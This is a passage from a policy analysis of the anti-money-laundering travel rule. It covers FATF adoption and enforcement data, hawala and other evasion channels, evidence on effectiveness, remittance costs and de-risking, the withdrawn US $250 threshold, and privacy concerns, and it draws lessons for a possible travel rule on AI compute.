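This leaves out only platforms that no one controls. FATF's standards cover platforms whose controllers are known and those whose controllers are hiding, although a regulator can't license someone it can't find. Signs of control include the power to change the software, set the fees or shut the platform down, and a small group holding most of the voting tokens. Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU) gives the firms it supervises similar advice in *Latest Updates from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, and tells them to check how a platform actually works before accepting its description of itself.

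So far the position has had little effect. In FATF's 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi platform on their territory that met the test. Four had imposed a licensing requirement on such platforms, two had licensed a platform, and one had taken enforcement action. ANI's *FATF Warns on Rising DeFi Misuse by Criminals, Urges Global Action* (2026) puts 60 percent of DeFi activity in North America and Europe, where regulators have more money and expertise, so shortages of these in poorer countries can't fully explain the low numbers.

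### From standard to law to enforcement

FATF's surveys show that the rule spread slowly. The table gives their results as reported in FATF's 2026 update, which omits the 2022 survey.

| Survey year | Had passed a travel rule for crypto-asset firms | Were passing one | Had done neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 of 90 (39%) | 27 | 28 |
| 2024 | 65 of 94 (69%) | 15 | 14 |
| 2025 | 85 of 117 (73%) | 14 | 18 |
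| 2026 | 91 of 109 (83%) | 11 | 7 |

These percentages overstate the rule's progress. Between 2025 and 2026 the share of jurisdictions with a law rose by ten percentage points, but only six more reported having one. The rest of the increase came from fewer jurisdictions responding. If 117 had responded again, the 91 with a law would have made up 78 percent. Some reports also count laws still in preparation. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) gave a figure of 99 jurisdictions for the previous year, but that includes 14 that had not finished legislating.

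FATF and its regional partner bodies cover 205 jurisdictions, of which 147 answered the 2026 survey. Governments reported on themselves, and nobody independently verified their answers. FATF did not ask the travel rule questions of governments that had yet to decide whether to allow crypto-asset firms, and it assumes that the 58 jurisdictions that did not reply have made no progress. The 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law are 44 percent of all 205. That figure understates adoption in one respect, because 21 jurisdictions ban crypto-assets and the firms that deal in them outright, and so have no use for a travel rule.

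Adoption looks better when measured by market share. FATF publishes a table of 69 jurisdictions, its own members and others with large crypto-asset sectors, which account for about 97 percent of the world market. Of these, 55 have passed the rule and six have banned crypto-asset firms. Kenya, Panama, Russia and Thailand are still working on it, and Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam said they had not passed it. Most of the market is therefore in places that have the rule on paper. But a launderer needs only one place that lacks it, and an exchange can move its registration more easily than a bank can move its branches.

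Outside assessments are much less favorable than the governments' own answers. By April 2026, evaluators had graded 149 jurisdictions on FATF's crypto-asset standards. On the criterion that includes the travel rule, 43 met or mostly met the requirements and 45 met none of them. Some grades date from as early as 2020, before many of the laws existed, and the criterion also covers customer checks and other precautions. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that some governments consider a law complete when an evaluator would find parts of it missing.

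Enforcement is further behind. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action over the travel rule. The update's summary calls this "almost half", but its own figures give 60 percent. Sending a firm written findings about its compliance counted as action, even without a fine. FATF's explanations are that many of the laws are recent, and that some regulators may have cases under way or may prefer to help firms fix their faults first.

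A regulator also has to know which firms exist. In the 2026 survey, 95 of 130 jurisdictions required crypto-asset firms to obtain a license or register, but only 76 had ever licensed or registered one. Governments told FATF they still struggle to identify the people and companies in this business. Ukraine reported that it had passed the travel rule but was still working on its law to license the firms.

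Most of the jurisdictions in FATF's count had passed a law about five years after the interpretive note of June 2019. After seven years, only 36 had taken any action to enforce it. The first three years were spent partly on building the data channels, without which a law could have achieved little. A travel rule for AI would start from a similar position, with no common message format and no register of the firms that would have to use it.

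Countries applied the rule at very different speeds, which the worldwide figures don't show. The United States treated its existing rule as covering crypto-asset firms from the start, South Korea had a working system in 2022, and the EU followed at the end of 2024. If a trade depends on suppliers in a few countries, how quickly those countries act matters more than the average. Crypto-assets are a hard case in this respect because anyone can set up an exchange almost anywhere and serve customers through a website.

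At a meeting in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2026, FATF agreed to carry out special reviews of jurisdictions with significant crypto-asset activity, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). Jurisdictions that fall short will face a faster follow-up process than usual and be offered training. FATF has not published the list of jurisdictions or the exact criteria for choosing them. It plans to release the first results in June 2027, eight years after it adopted the interpretive note, and a second set in October 2027.

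## How is the rule evaded, and does it reduce crime?

Some people avoid the travel rule by sending money through a channel where nobody passes on their names, such as a self-hosted crypto wallet or a hawala broker. Others use an ordinary bank but give it the name of a person or company that investigators can't trace to them.

### A hawala transfer, step by step

Suppose the sender in Lyon takes the 1,500 dollars in cash to a grocer who also works as a hawala broker. Brokers often have another business, such as a travel agency or a phone shop, according to FATF's *The Role of Hawala and Other Similar Service Providers in Money Laundering* (2013). The grocer charges a small fee and gives the sender a code, which the sender passes to the cousin by phone. The grocer also messages the code, the amount, and the cousin's name and phone number to a partner in Dakar, a cloth trader.

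The cousin goes to the cloth trader's shop, gives the code and collects the money. As Han and Ireland explain in the *World Customs Journal*, the second broker pays from their own cash reserves, so no money has crossed the border. The grocer now owes the cloth trader 1,500 dollars.

The brokers can clear the debt in several ways. If a family in Dakar wants to send 900 dollars to a daughter studying in Lyon, the family pays the cloth trader, the grocer pays the daughter, and the debt falls to 600 dollars. If an importer in Dakar then needs to pay a French supplier 400 dollars for spare parts, the importer pays the cloth trader, the grocer pays the supplier in Lyon, and the debt falls to 200 dollars. The grocer could have shipped the cloth trader 400 dollars' worth of phones instead. A courier carries the last 200 dollars to Dakar in cash.

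| Event | What the grocer still owes |
|---|---|
| The cousin collects 1,500 dollars in Dakar | 1,500 dollars |
| The daughter collects 900 dollars in Lyon | 600 dollars |
| The grocer pays the importer's 400-dollar bill | 200 dollars |
| The courier delivers 200 dollars in cash | Nothing |

Brokers can also pass a debt around a larger network. If the cloth trader has a customer who wants to pay someone in Mogadishu, the grocer can find a broker there who owes the grocer money and ask that broker to make the payment.

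Migrants mostly send money in one direction, so the debts between two brokers rarely cancel out completely. Many brokers settle the difference through a bank. In Sweden, they typically add up the transfers over a month or another agreed period and send the balance abroad as a lump sum. The bank can correctly name both brokers in its message and satisfy the travel rule without identifying any of the customers whose transfers make up the balance.

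FATF found that many brokers keep detailed ledgers because they need to track who owes what. But the person who pays the recipient may not know who sent the money, and investigators often can't easily use an unregulated broker's records. Criminal brokers also falsify records. For example, a broker who runs a travel agency can use customers' identity documents to record a drug dealer's cash under a customer's name.

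### Honest customers and an unknown amount of money

A registered hawala broker who checks customers and passes on their details complies with the travel rule, so using hawala is not in itself evasion. Most hawala customers appear to be migrants sending small sums to their families, although nobody has counted them.

For its 2013 report, FATF asked governments why people use these networks. Of the 22 that answered, 20 mentioned lower prices, 18 speed, and 17 a lack of banks in the receiving country. Only 10 mentioned hiding criminal proceeds. FATF noted that some answers reflected perceptions more than actual cases.

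Some governments reported that brokers usually charged 25 to 50 percent of what a bank would, though brokers are cheaper mainly on routes that banks find difficult or risky to serve. A broker could often deliver money within hours, while a bank might take days. In parts of Somalia and Afghanistan, brokers were often the only way to send money. Migrants without legal residence may be unable to open a bank account in the country where they work. According to guidance from the Central Bank of the UAE, migrants with little education often prefer a broker who speaks their language and belongs to their community.

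Estimates of the size of these networks are poor. Of the 21 governments that answered FATF's question about size, only eight provided any information. Some guessed that unregulated brokers handled between 10 and 50 percent of remittances, but FATF warned that these figures were largely anecdotal. Hawala has been a major service in a few countries. A 2005 World Bank study cited by FATF estimated that it facilitated 80 to 90 percent of economic activity in Afghanistan.

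A FATF report on underground banking, published on 3 September 2026, drew on evidence from more than 50 jurisdictions. Nearly 90 percent of those that responded to its survey had underground banking networks on their territory, according to Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes 'money laundering as a service'* (2026). More than 80 percent considered them one of the main channels or techniques of professional money launderers. These percentages count jurisdictions, so they are little guide to how much money is involved, but FATF described cases in which criminals laundered more than 500 million euros within a few months.

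The 2026 report also describes how criminal groups increasingly outsource laundering to specialist brokers, who run hawala networks as businesses and coordinate through encrypted messaging apps. Some brokers now settle their debts in stablecoins, which move much faster than a shipment of phones and are easier to carry than cash.

### What registration has achieved

Governments became much more interested in hawala after the September 11 attacks because of its alleged role in financing terrorism. In *Hawala*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, El-Qorchi (2002) asked whether governments should regulate hawala. By 2013, slightly more than half of the countries that FATF surveyed had banned it. The others allowed brokers to operate if they registered or obtained a license.

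In most countries that offered registration, relatively few hawala brokers had registered. Governments that had legalized hawala largely believed this had moved some remittances into legal channels, but they were judging their own policy. Many countries had never used the penalties they had available. FATF concluded that in the decade after the September 11 attacks the world had been "largely ineffective" in supervising these brokers.

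Brokers have an incentive not to register because customer checks, record-keeping and inspections cost money, and unregistered competitors can keep their fees low. Even a registered broker may be unable to get identity data to the other end of a transfer. Few countries required brokers to work only with licensed or registered partners abroad, so the grocer in Lyon could follow every rule and still depend on an unregistered cloth trader in Dakar.

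Providing informal money-transfer services without registration is now a crime in most countries, according to FATF. Yet its September 2026 report says that criminal use of these services is growing, as Reuters' *Misuse of informal money-transfer networks is growing worldwide, global watchdog says* (2026) also noted. Development organizations worry that strict rules lead honest brokers, as well as criminals, to operate in secret. FATF found little hard evidence of this in 2013, though it may be true.

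### Hiding behind a complete payment message

Bank customers can try to stay below the threshold at which the full rule applies by splitting a payment, for example by sending 9,000 dollars as ten transfers of 900. Even a small transfer carries both names and account numbers, but the bank doesn't normally have to verify them, so splitting is most useful to someone who has already given a false name.

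The best evidence that customers respond to a threshold comes from crypto-assets. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice*, collected data on 150 million trades between crypto-assets and ordinary currencies from the summer of 2020. Some countries required exchanges to check customers' identities only for trades of at least 1,000 dollars or euros. On exchanges in these countries, Nershi found unusually many trades just below the threshold. Exchanges in the United States and Australia, which required checks on all customers, had no such cluster, and neither did exchanges that had no duty to check anyone.

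The excess bitcoin trades alone were worth between $8.6 million and $246.8 million over about two months, depending on the currency in which the threshold was set. Nershi could not tell whether any particular trade was criminal, and some of these customers may have wanted privacy. But the check was free and customers had to complete it only once, so saving money or effort explains little of the pattern.

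By contrast, Ferwerda and colleagues found no evidence of splitting when they searched anonymized transactions from a Danish bank, Spar Nord, for clusters just below particular amounts, according to Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*. Launderers may not have known the threshold they had to stay below. Another possible explanation is that account holders would have gained little by splitting their deposits, because the bank had already identified them.

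Launderers can also pay a nominee, someone who lends their name to a transaction or company. Swedish authorities told FATF that individuals increasingly let other people use their bank accounts for international transfers. In Germany, some illegal brokers sent customers' money through a registered transfer company but gave their own names as the sender. In both cases the bank or transfer company can verify the name it has and pass on accurate details, but those details don't identify the person behind the payment.

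False trade invoices hide the purpose of a payment. Suppose a French company sells goods worth 50,000 dollars to an accomplice in Senegal and invoices 80,000. The accomplice pays the invoice through a bank, which correctly identifies both companies, and 30,000 dollars of criminal money arrives in France as business income. A bank would have to know what the goods were worth to notice. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), from the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, a group of public and private organizations, reports that participants at the coalition's October 2026 summit said governments still give too little attention to this kind of laundering.

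Shell companies have no real business, but they can hold bank accounts, issue invoices and send payments in their own names. Someone can buy one online within hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. FATF's standards therefore require that investigators be able to trace a shell company to its beneficial owner, and rely largely on the firms that sell these companies to check who is buying.

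### Global Shell Games

The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether incorporation firms carry out the check by posing as customers and asking firms around the world for anonymous companies. They report the results in *Global Shell Games*.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers used Google to search every country for incorporation firms and found 3,773, including 1,785 in the United States. They invented 21 consultants from different countries, who each wanted a company for ordinary reasons such as confidentiality or lower taxes. In 2010 and 2011, the researchers emailed the firms under these names to ask what a company would cost and which identity documents the firms would need.

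The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality and the wording of the email to make some customers look much riskier than others. The riskiest resembled corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. The researchers approached each firm twice, at least three months apart to make it less likely to notice the experiment. If a firm replied without mentioning documents, they asked again.

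A firm counted as fully compliant if it required an authenticated copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport, and as partially compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy. A firm that offered to set up a company without any identification counted as non-compliant.

Of the 7,146 approaches, 616 produced an offer that required no identification, which was 22 percent of the replies. A customer who kept emailing firms would have needed about 11 attempts, on average, to find one willing to sell an untraceable company.

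Firms in offshore financial centers complied with the rule much better than their reputation suggests. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 of them to be offered a company without any identity check, compared with 12 firms in developing countries and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. American firms rarely answered, but 274 of their 660 replies offered a company without a check, even though the United States had done much to spread the rule requiring one.

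The firms also responded to a suspicious consultant in much the same way as to a harmless one, although FATF expects them to adjust their checks to the customer's risk (the "risk-based approach").

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The table compares the results of the two rounds. The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
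|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for authenticated identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an ordinary copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Findley and colleagues call their comparison tentative because the second round used a more thorough search and the industry had changed. The difference in non-compliance is too small to show that firms had become worse, but there is no sign of improvement either, even though many governments had tightened their rules over the decade. Some of them had created public registers of beneficial owners without requiring proof of what people declared, and the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

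Findley and colleagues found that incorporation firms tended to comply more in jurisdictions that had stricter anti-laundering laws in 2010. The relationship was modest, with differences in law accounting for about 17 percent of the variation in compliance.

The experiment has limits as evidence about the travel rule. The researchers measured offers, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. A launderer also needs a bank account for the company, and the bank must itself identify the owner. In a related study, the researchers asked banks to open accounts for shell companies, and the banks also gave little weight to risk. If the bank also fails to identify the owner, the payment message will not reveal who it is.

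### Do anti-laundering rules reduce crime?

Most research on effectiveness examines anti-money-laundering rules as a whole, including customer checks, suspicious transaction reports and powers to confiscate money. In one of the harshest assessments, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol concluded that the system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year, while criminals generate an estimated $3 trillion.

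Pol acknowledged that the data were poor and the findings could not be definitive. The larger number is especially uncertain. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data*, concluded that there are no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, worldwide or in individual countries. They therefore didn't consider a reduction in laundering a plausible measure of success.

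Pol's percentage could therefore be far off, but the true share would be large only if the error were enormous. If criminals generated only 300 billion dollars, a tenth of the estimate, authorities would still intercept about 1 percent of it.

The rules are also meant to discourage crime and help the police solve it, so a low share does not prove that they fail. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviews this wider evidence at length and finds no sign that money laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive.

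The price of laundering is a useful indicator because it doesn't require knowing the total amount laundered. If the rules made laundering riskier, launderers should charge more. FATF reported in 2026 that professional laundering networks now offer lower commission rates, which suggests that competition or better technology has outweighed any added risk.

FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, disputed Nazzari and Reuter's conclusion at a conference in the Bahamas in January 2025. Sharman reports that Weil called the system a work in progress and said FATF's next round of country evaluations would emphasize effectiveness much more. Another objection at the conference was that nobody knows how much laundering there would be without the rules. A criminal who gives up a scheme because no bank will open an account doesn't appear in any seizure statistics.

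That objection weakens the claim that the rules have failed, but it makes success just as hard to show. FATF has had more than three decades to collect evidence of deterrence. According to GCFFC, participants at the October 2026 summit, many of whom work in the system, still described its preventive effect as unmeasured.

The records have not visibly reduced crime, but there is better evidence that they help investigators. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value* (2025) summarizes American findings, from Nazzari and Reuter's review, that reports from banks, casinos and other firms often support investigations of drug traffickers, people smugglers and other criminals who launder large sums. The reports add details or confirm what the police already suspect.

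Researchers disagree about why the wider effect is hard to find. Nazzari and Reuter attribute much of the problem to poor implementation. Governments that promoted the rules have not applied important parts of them at home. The United States, for example, has left out lawyers and real estate agents. Regulators have also supervised banks badly, and banks can profit from launderers' business, which gives them a reason not to look closely. Nearly every large bank in the United States and Western Europe has paid a fine, often in the billions, for breaking the rules, and some violations involved the board of directors. Studies found that these fines either had no effect on banks' share prices or raised them.

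Pol calls blaming the banks "a convenient fiction" and thinks the design may be at fault. Some of Nazzari and Reuter's findings support this view. Much drug money never needs laundering, since dealers receive cash and spend it on more drugs and everyday expenses, so even perfect checks at every bank would not catch it.

If poor implementation is the main problem, copying the rules might work much better in an industry with a few large firms and a determined regulator, but a new version would have the same weaknesses if the design is at fault. Global Shell Games shows that implementation is poor, but not that better implementation would reduce crime. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the "success" of customer checks in finance as a reason to extend them to compute, but the evidence does not support this argument in either case.

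### How much of this applies to the travel rule?

None of these findings isolates the effect of the travel rule. Pol's percentage and Nazzari and Reuter's conclusions cover the whole system, and Global Shell Games tested whether firms identify their customers. Nershi also studied customer checks, because the trades only exchanged crypto-assets and ordinary currencies, without sending anything to another person. The travel rule could therefore be useful within an ineffective system, or add nothing to customer checks that already work.

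It is also hard to tell how much money has moved to hawala because of the travel rule. Hawala networks existed for centuries before the rule, and most of the reasons people give for using them have nothing to do with identity data. A few governments told FATF in 2013 that stricter checks at banks might make unregulated brokers more attractive to launderers, but they offered no before-and-after measurements.

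The main argument for the rule is that it helps investigators trace payments and helps banks write suspicious transaction reports. Both benefits are plausible, but the American evidence concerns the reports as a whole and doesn't show how many depended on information from another bank.

Researchers can test the rule more directly with crypto-assets, because countries introduced it at different times and anyone can read a public blockchain. They could check whether transfers from a country's exchanges to self-hosted wallets rose after the rule took effect there, relative to transfers from exchanges elsewhere. Nershi used this method to study customer checks in the British Virgin Islands. After the territory introduced checks above a threshold, a larger share of trades on its exchanges fell just below it, while there was no such change on unregulated exchanges. A study of the travel rule would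 be harder, because researchers would have to know which addresses belong to exchanges and which to private individuals.

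## What does the rule cost, and who pays?

Suppose that checking the names on a transfer costs a bank five dollars, whatever the amount. If the bank recovers that cost through a flat fee, a person sending a 200-dollar remittance pays 2.5 percent of the transfer, while a company paying a 100,000-dollar invoice pays 0.005 percent. A buyer of a large computing cluster is more like the company.

The cost also depends on the customer. A bank can automatically fill in a message for an account holder from details it already has. A shop that takes cash from strangers may have to check their identity documents at the counter, and its customers tend to send small sums.

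### What it costs to send 200 dollars

Sending a small sum abroad costs an average of 6.36 percent of the amount sent, according to the World Bank's *Remittance Prices Worldwide* (2025), a database covering 367 routes between countries. According to the payments research firm FXC Intelligence, the G20 countries aim to cut the average for a 200-dollar remittance to 3 percent or less by 2030, with no route above 5 percent, in line with the UN's development goals. The table gives averages by type of provider from the payments company Inpay, which puts the overall average for the third quarter of 2025 at 6.3 percent.

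| Provider | Average price | Price of sending 200 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 14.9% | $29.80 |
| Post office | 5.5% | $11.00 |
| Money-transfer company | 4.7% | $9.40 |
| Mobile operator | 4.6% | $9.20 |
| All providers | 6.3% | $12.60 |
| Target for 2030 | 3% | $6.00 |

These prices combine the provider's fee with what it earns on the exchange rate. They don't list the provider's compliance spending separately.

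The indirect evidence suggests that the travel rule accounts for little of the price of a remittance. Banks and money-transfer companies are both subject to it, yet banks charge three times as much. The World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* reports that the average price fell from more than 9 percent in 2009 to around 6 percent, while FATF extended the rule to cover the payee. The same article cites research finding that a domestic fast payment system in the sending or receiving country lowers the price of a 200-dollar remittance by 0.3 to 1 percentage point. These systems let a transfer company complete the last leg of a payment without a costly chain of banks, but they lower prices mainly by increasing competition. Prices also vary by region, and sending money to Sub-Saharan Africa cost 8.16 percent at the end of 2024, according to the World Bank.

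In the Federal Register (2020), the US regulator FinCEN estimated that keeping and passing on the required records takes a money-transfer company 28 hours a year and a bank 112. At FinCEN's labor rate of $24 an hour, that costs about $670 and $2,700 respectively. These figures are averages across firms of all sizes and exclude software. Even so, they are small compared with what firms spend on the wider system of customer checks, monitoring and sanctions screening.

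Those wider checks can raise the price a customer pays without being listed as a fee. The World Bank says that digital transfers cost about 4 percent on average and cash transfers about 7 percent, and that rigid identity checks leave undocumented migrants dependent on cash services. The difference is six dollars on a 200-dollar remittance, or 72 dollars a year for someone who sends that amount every month. Cash services cost more partly because they need shops and staff, but a migrant who can't pass the check has to bear that expense.

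Using an informal broker to avoid the rule does not always save money. Governments told FATF in 2013 that hawala brokers usually charged less than banks, but in a 2025 survey of Kenyan households, hundi, a similar informal system, was among the most expensive ways to receive money from abroad. Mumanyi (2026), in *Average transaction cost by remittance channels*, reports that digital and crypto-asset services were among the cheapest.

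### How Somali transfer companies lost their banks

Some customers lose the service altogether. A bank that holds an account for a money-transfer company must judge whether the company checks its own customers properly. The account earns the bank modest fees, while a serious mistake can lead to a very large fine. Many banks have responded by closing the accounts of whole classes of customers, or of customers in whole countries, a practice known as de-risking.

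Somalia had almost no banks with links abroad after its government collapsed in 1991, and families came to rely on transfer companies that had grown out of hawala networks. By the early 2010s, Somalis abroad were sending home an estimated $1.3 billion a year, more than the country received in foreign aid. The companies could pay out money in Somalia without a bank, but they needed bank accounts in the countries where their customers lived to deposit cash and send it to clearing houses in Dubai.

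In May 2013 the British bank Barclays told many of its money-transfer customers that it would close their accounts. One of these customers was Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia. Dahabshiil won a court injunction that November, which kept its account open until a trial, but it settled with Barclays in April 2014 and agreed to leave the bank.

Merchants Bank of California handled an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the money sent from the United States to Somalia. In June 2014 its regulator ordered it to strengthen its anti-money-laundering controls, and on 6 February 2015 it closed the accounts of the Somali money-transfer companies. The Australian bank Westpac stopped serving such companies at about the same time.

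Later estimates still put remittances to Somalia above a billion dollars a year, but the route had changed. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that all four Somali transfer companies it had interviewed had lost bank accounts and were moving money outside the banking system. Some transfer companies had to move cash, which increased the risk of theft. It also left investigators with less information, because a cash declaration at an airport identifies only the courier, not the hundreds of people whose remittances are in the bag.

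FISCA (2022), which represents American check-cashing and money-transfer firms, quotes a US official who warned of the same result in the United States, where customers without such firms might turn to less regulated channels. More than a quarter of American households use these firms.

The travel rule was only part of the reason for the closures. The banks had to consider every anti-laundering and sanctions law, in a country where al-Shabaab, an armed group allied with Al-Qaeda, controlled territory and collected taxes. But a similar rule in another industry could have the same effect if a provider risks a heavy penalty for one bad customer and earns little from similar customers.

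Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks*, found that the number of banks carrying payments for foreign banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Low profits also drove banks out of this business, so compliance can't explain the whole decline.

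*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) uses data from SWIFT, the network that carries most banks' cross-border payment messages. After FATF put a country on its list of high-risk jurisdictions, the number of payments the country received from abroad fell by up to 10 percent, while the number it sent did not change.

*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) follows companies in emerging Europe whose banks had lost their foreign partners because of stricter enforcement against financial crime. The companies, most of which had presumably done nothing wrong, exported less, made up only part of the loss with sales at home, and employed fewer people.

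### Why the American threshold is still 3,000 dollars

A threshold spares small senders some of these costs but leaves fewer records of small criminal payments. In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed cutting the American threshold from $3,000 to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, while leaving it unchanged for domestic ones. A $1,500 transfer from Chicago to Dakar would have become subject to the rule.

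Their main evidence came from about 2,000 suspicious activity reports that money-transfer companies filed between 2016 and 2019 and that FinCEN linked to possible terrorist financing. The reports covered 1.29 million transfers, 99 percent of which crossed the US border. The median transfer was 255 dollars, compared with 283 dollars in reports that FinCEN linked to fentanyl trafficking.

The agencies considered FATF's 1,000-dollar threshold but rejected it because it would have missed more than 88 percent of the transfers possibly linked to terrorism. The median of those transfers was 255 dollars, so even a 250-dollar threshold could have missed nearly half. Having no threshold would have caught them all, but FinCEN worried about the burden on small firms.

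It is hard to tell how much a lower threshold would have helped, because firms had already noticed and reported every transfer in FinCEN's sample. The agencies answered that firms overlook some suspicious payments, and that a pattern may become visible only when someone combines many records. But the agencies did not compare the suspect transfers with ordinary ones. Migrants also commonly send a few hundred dollars at a time, so the small sums do little to distinguish a terrorist's payment from a family's.

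The agencies also cited criminal cases. In one, a man had wired 250 dollars, exactly the proposed limit, to a terrorist group. In another, the defendant allegedly sent 1,500 dollars to an account inside the United States. The proposal would not have affected that transfer, although a co-defendant later sent the money abroad.

FinCEN estimated that the whole proposal, which also clarified the rule for crypto-assets, would take firms 3.3 million hours a year and cost at least $79.58 million, not counting new software. People in the United States send well over $50 billion in remittances each year. Even if firms had recovered the full amount from those customers, the average price of a remittance would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. The increase could have been much larger at a small shop with few customers.

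To show that the benefits could exceed this cost, FinCEN imagined a terrorist attack that causes $30 billion in damage. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by about 0.26 percentage points. FinCEN called such a reduction "very small", but that depends on how likely the attack was to begin with. If it would otherwise happen once a century, the yearly chance is 1 percent, and the rule would have to prevent about a quarter of such attacks. FinCEN also expected the rule to help fight other crimes, but did not put a dollar value on that benefit.

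The industry was divided over the plan. BAFT (2020), writing with other bank associations, supported the 250-dollar threshold for payments into and out of the country, as long as it did not apply to payments between US accounts. The American Bankers Association opposed the plan, questioning its cost and its benefit to law enforcement, and complained that the agencies had relied on public comments from 2006 (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers*, 2020).

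According to those old comments, almost all banks already kept records of every transfer, whatever its size, while many money-transfer companies kept them only for transfers of about 1,000 dollars or more. The change would therefore have been hardest on the companies that serve people without bank accounts. NASCUS's *Letter backs changes to BSA recordkeeping, travel rule regs* (2020) reports that the association of state credit union supervisors broadly supported the plan but also warned that storing the extra data could significantly burden some institutions.

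NAFCU, a credit union association, and the Electronic Transactions Association (2020), which represents payment companies, objected that a $250 threshold was far below FATF's. Heritage Foundation's *FinCEN Should Not Lower Money Transmission Thresholds* criticized the 30-day comment period, which fell when transfer companies were renewing their state licenses. A company operating nationwide had 49 to renew.

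The agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Some commenters said the lower threshold would make remittances harder to send and push people toward services with less oversight. The Justice Department's money-laundering section, which supported a lower threshold, had warned in 2006 that criminals might split their payments to stay below the new limit, and that these small transfers would be difficult to tell from honest ones.

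FinCEN and the Federal Reserve announced on 6 November 2026 that they were withdrawing the proposal. According to 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026), they said that the crypto-asset industry had changed since the rule was proposed and that further public comment would help. They did not base the decision on the proposal's cost to small senders. Any new version will need another consultation. A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had formally withdrawn its 2020 proposal on self-hosted wallets as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda.

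Some commenters wanted a higher threshold instead, because of inflation. Gayed (2026), in *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule*, calculates that $3,000 today buys what $1,359 bought in 1995, when the agencies chose the figure. Inflation has therefore extended the rule to transfers worth less than half the original threshold in real terms, without anyone deciding to extend it.

### Who might the 2025 revision shut out?

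A typical family remittance of 200 dollars falls below FATF's threshold, but a larger sum for school fees or a funeral may exceed it, and the sender must then provide an address. A migrant who shares a room and receives no bills may struggle to prove an address, even after years as a customer of the bank.

FATF received more than 300 responses in two rounds of consultation before it adopted the revision. It responded to the concern about exclusion by stating in the rule that it does not intend to harm financial inclusion through overly rigid standards. CGAP still considers it an open question whether the revision will help or hinder vulnerable people.

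A statement of intent may not change much about how banks treat customers. A regulator can penalize a bank for missing or unverified details, but a bank that turns away an honest customer usually loses only the fee. The 2012 version of the rule already asked countries to consider financial inclusion and the risk of "driving transactions underground" when setting thresholds. That version was in force when Barclays and Merchants closed their Somali customers' accounts.

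Whether banks refuse customers with irregular addresses will depend largely on how examiners treat the flexibility that FATF's draft guidance allows. Refusing is safer for a bank if examiners mark every irregular address as a fault instead of accepting the bank's reasonable judgment.

### When identity data serves another purpose

FinCEN's cost estimate counted the time of staff at banks and transfer companies. Coin Center, which advocates for crypto-asset users, argued in its *Comments to the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2020) that the agencies also had to count the cost to individuals and society. The digital-rights group EFF saw the $250 proposal as part of an attempt to extend the "widespread financial surveillance" of traditional banking.

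Lost privacy is hard to value, partly because customers can't know what a later government will do with their details. The Patriot Act of 2001 allowed American banks to share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or fraud. On 12 June 2026, the Treasury issued guidance that allows them to share it in real time and for more reasons. *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (Sweet, 2026) reports that those reasons now include signs historically tied to immigration status.

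One such sign is an individual taxpayer identification number. The US tax agency issues these numbers to people who must file taxes but can't get a social security number, and undocumented immigrants are disproportionately likely to have one. Someone who got the number to comply with tax law and gave it to a bank for an identity check may now attract attention for having it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the accompanying advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers" and presented the measures as a way to fight cartels, fraud and labor exploitation. An executive order in May had stopped short of requiring banks to collect citizenship information. The industry had lobbied against that requirement, and immigration advocates had warned that it would drive undocumented people out of the financial system. Those who leave will likely send cash instead, which costs more.

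The June measures concern banks' files on their customers and don't depend on the travel rule, but the withdrawn 2020 proposal would have created more such files. Money-transfer companies would have had to ask for a Social Security or employer identification number when an occasional customer sent between $250 and $3,000 abroad. The agencies considered waiving this requirement but decided against it because a waiver would have made it easier for criminals to use false identities.

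Governments have also found new uses for payment messages. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT and searched them for terrorist financing. Bank customers learned of this only when newspapers revealed it in June 2006. A 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States allows the Treasury to search the data it receives from Europe only for counterterrorism purposes.

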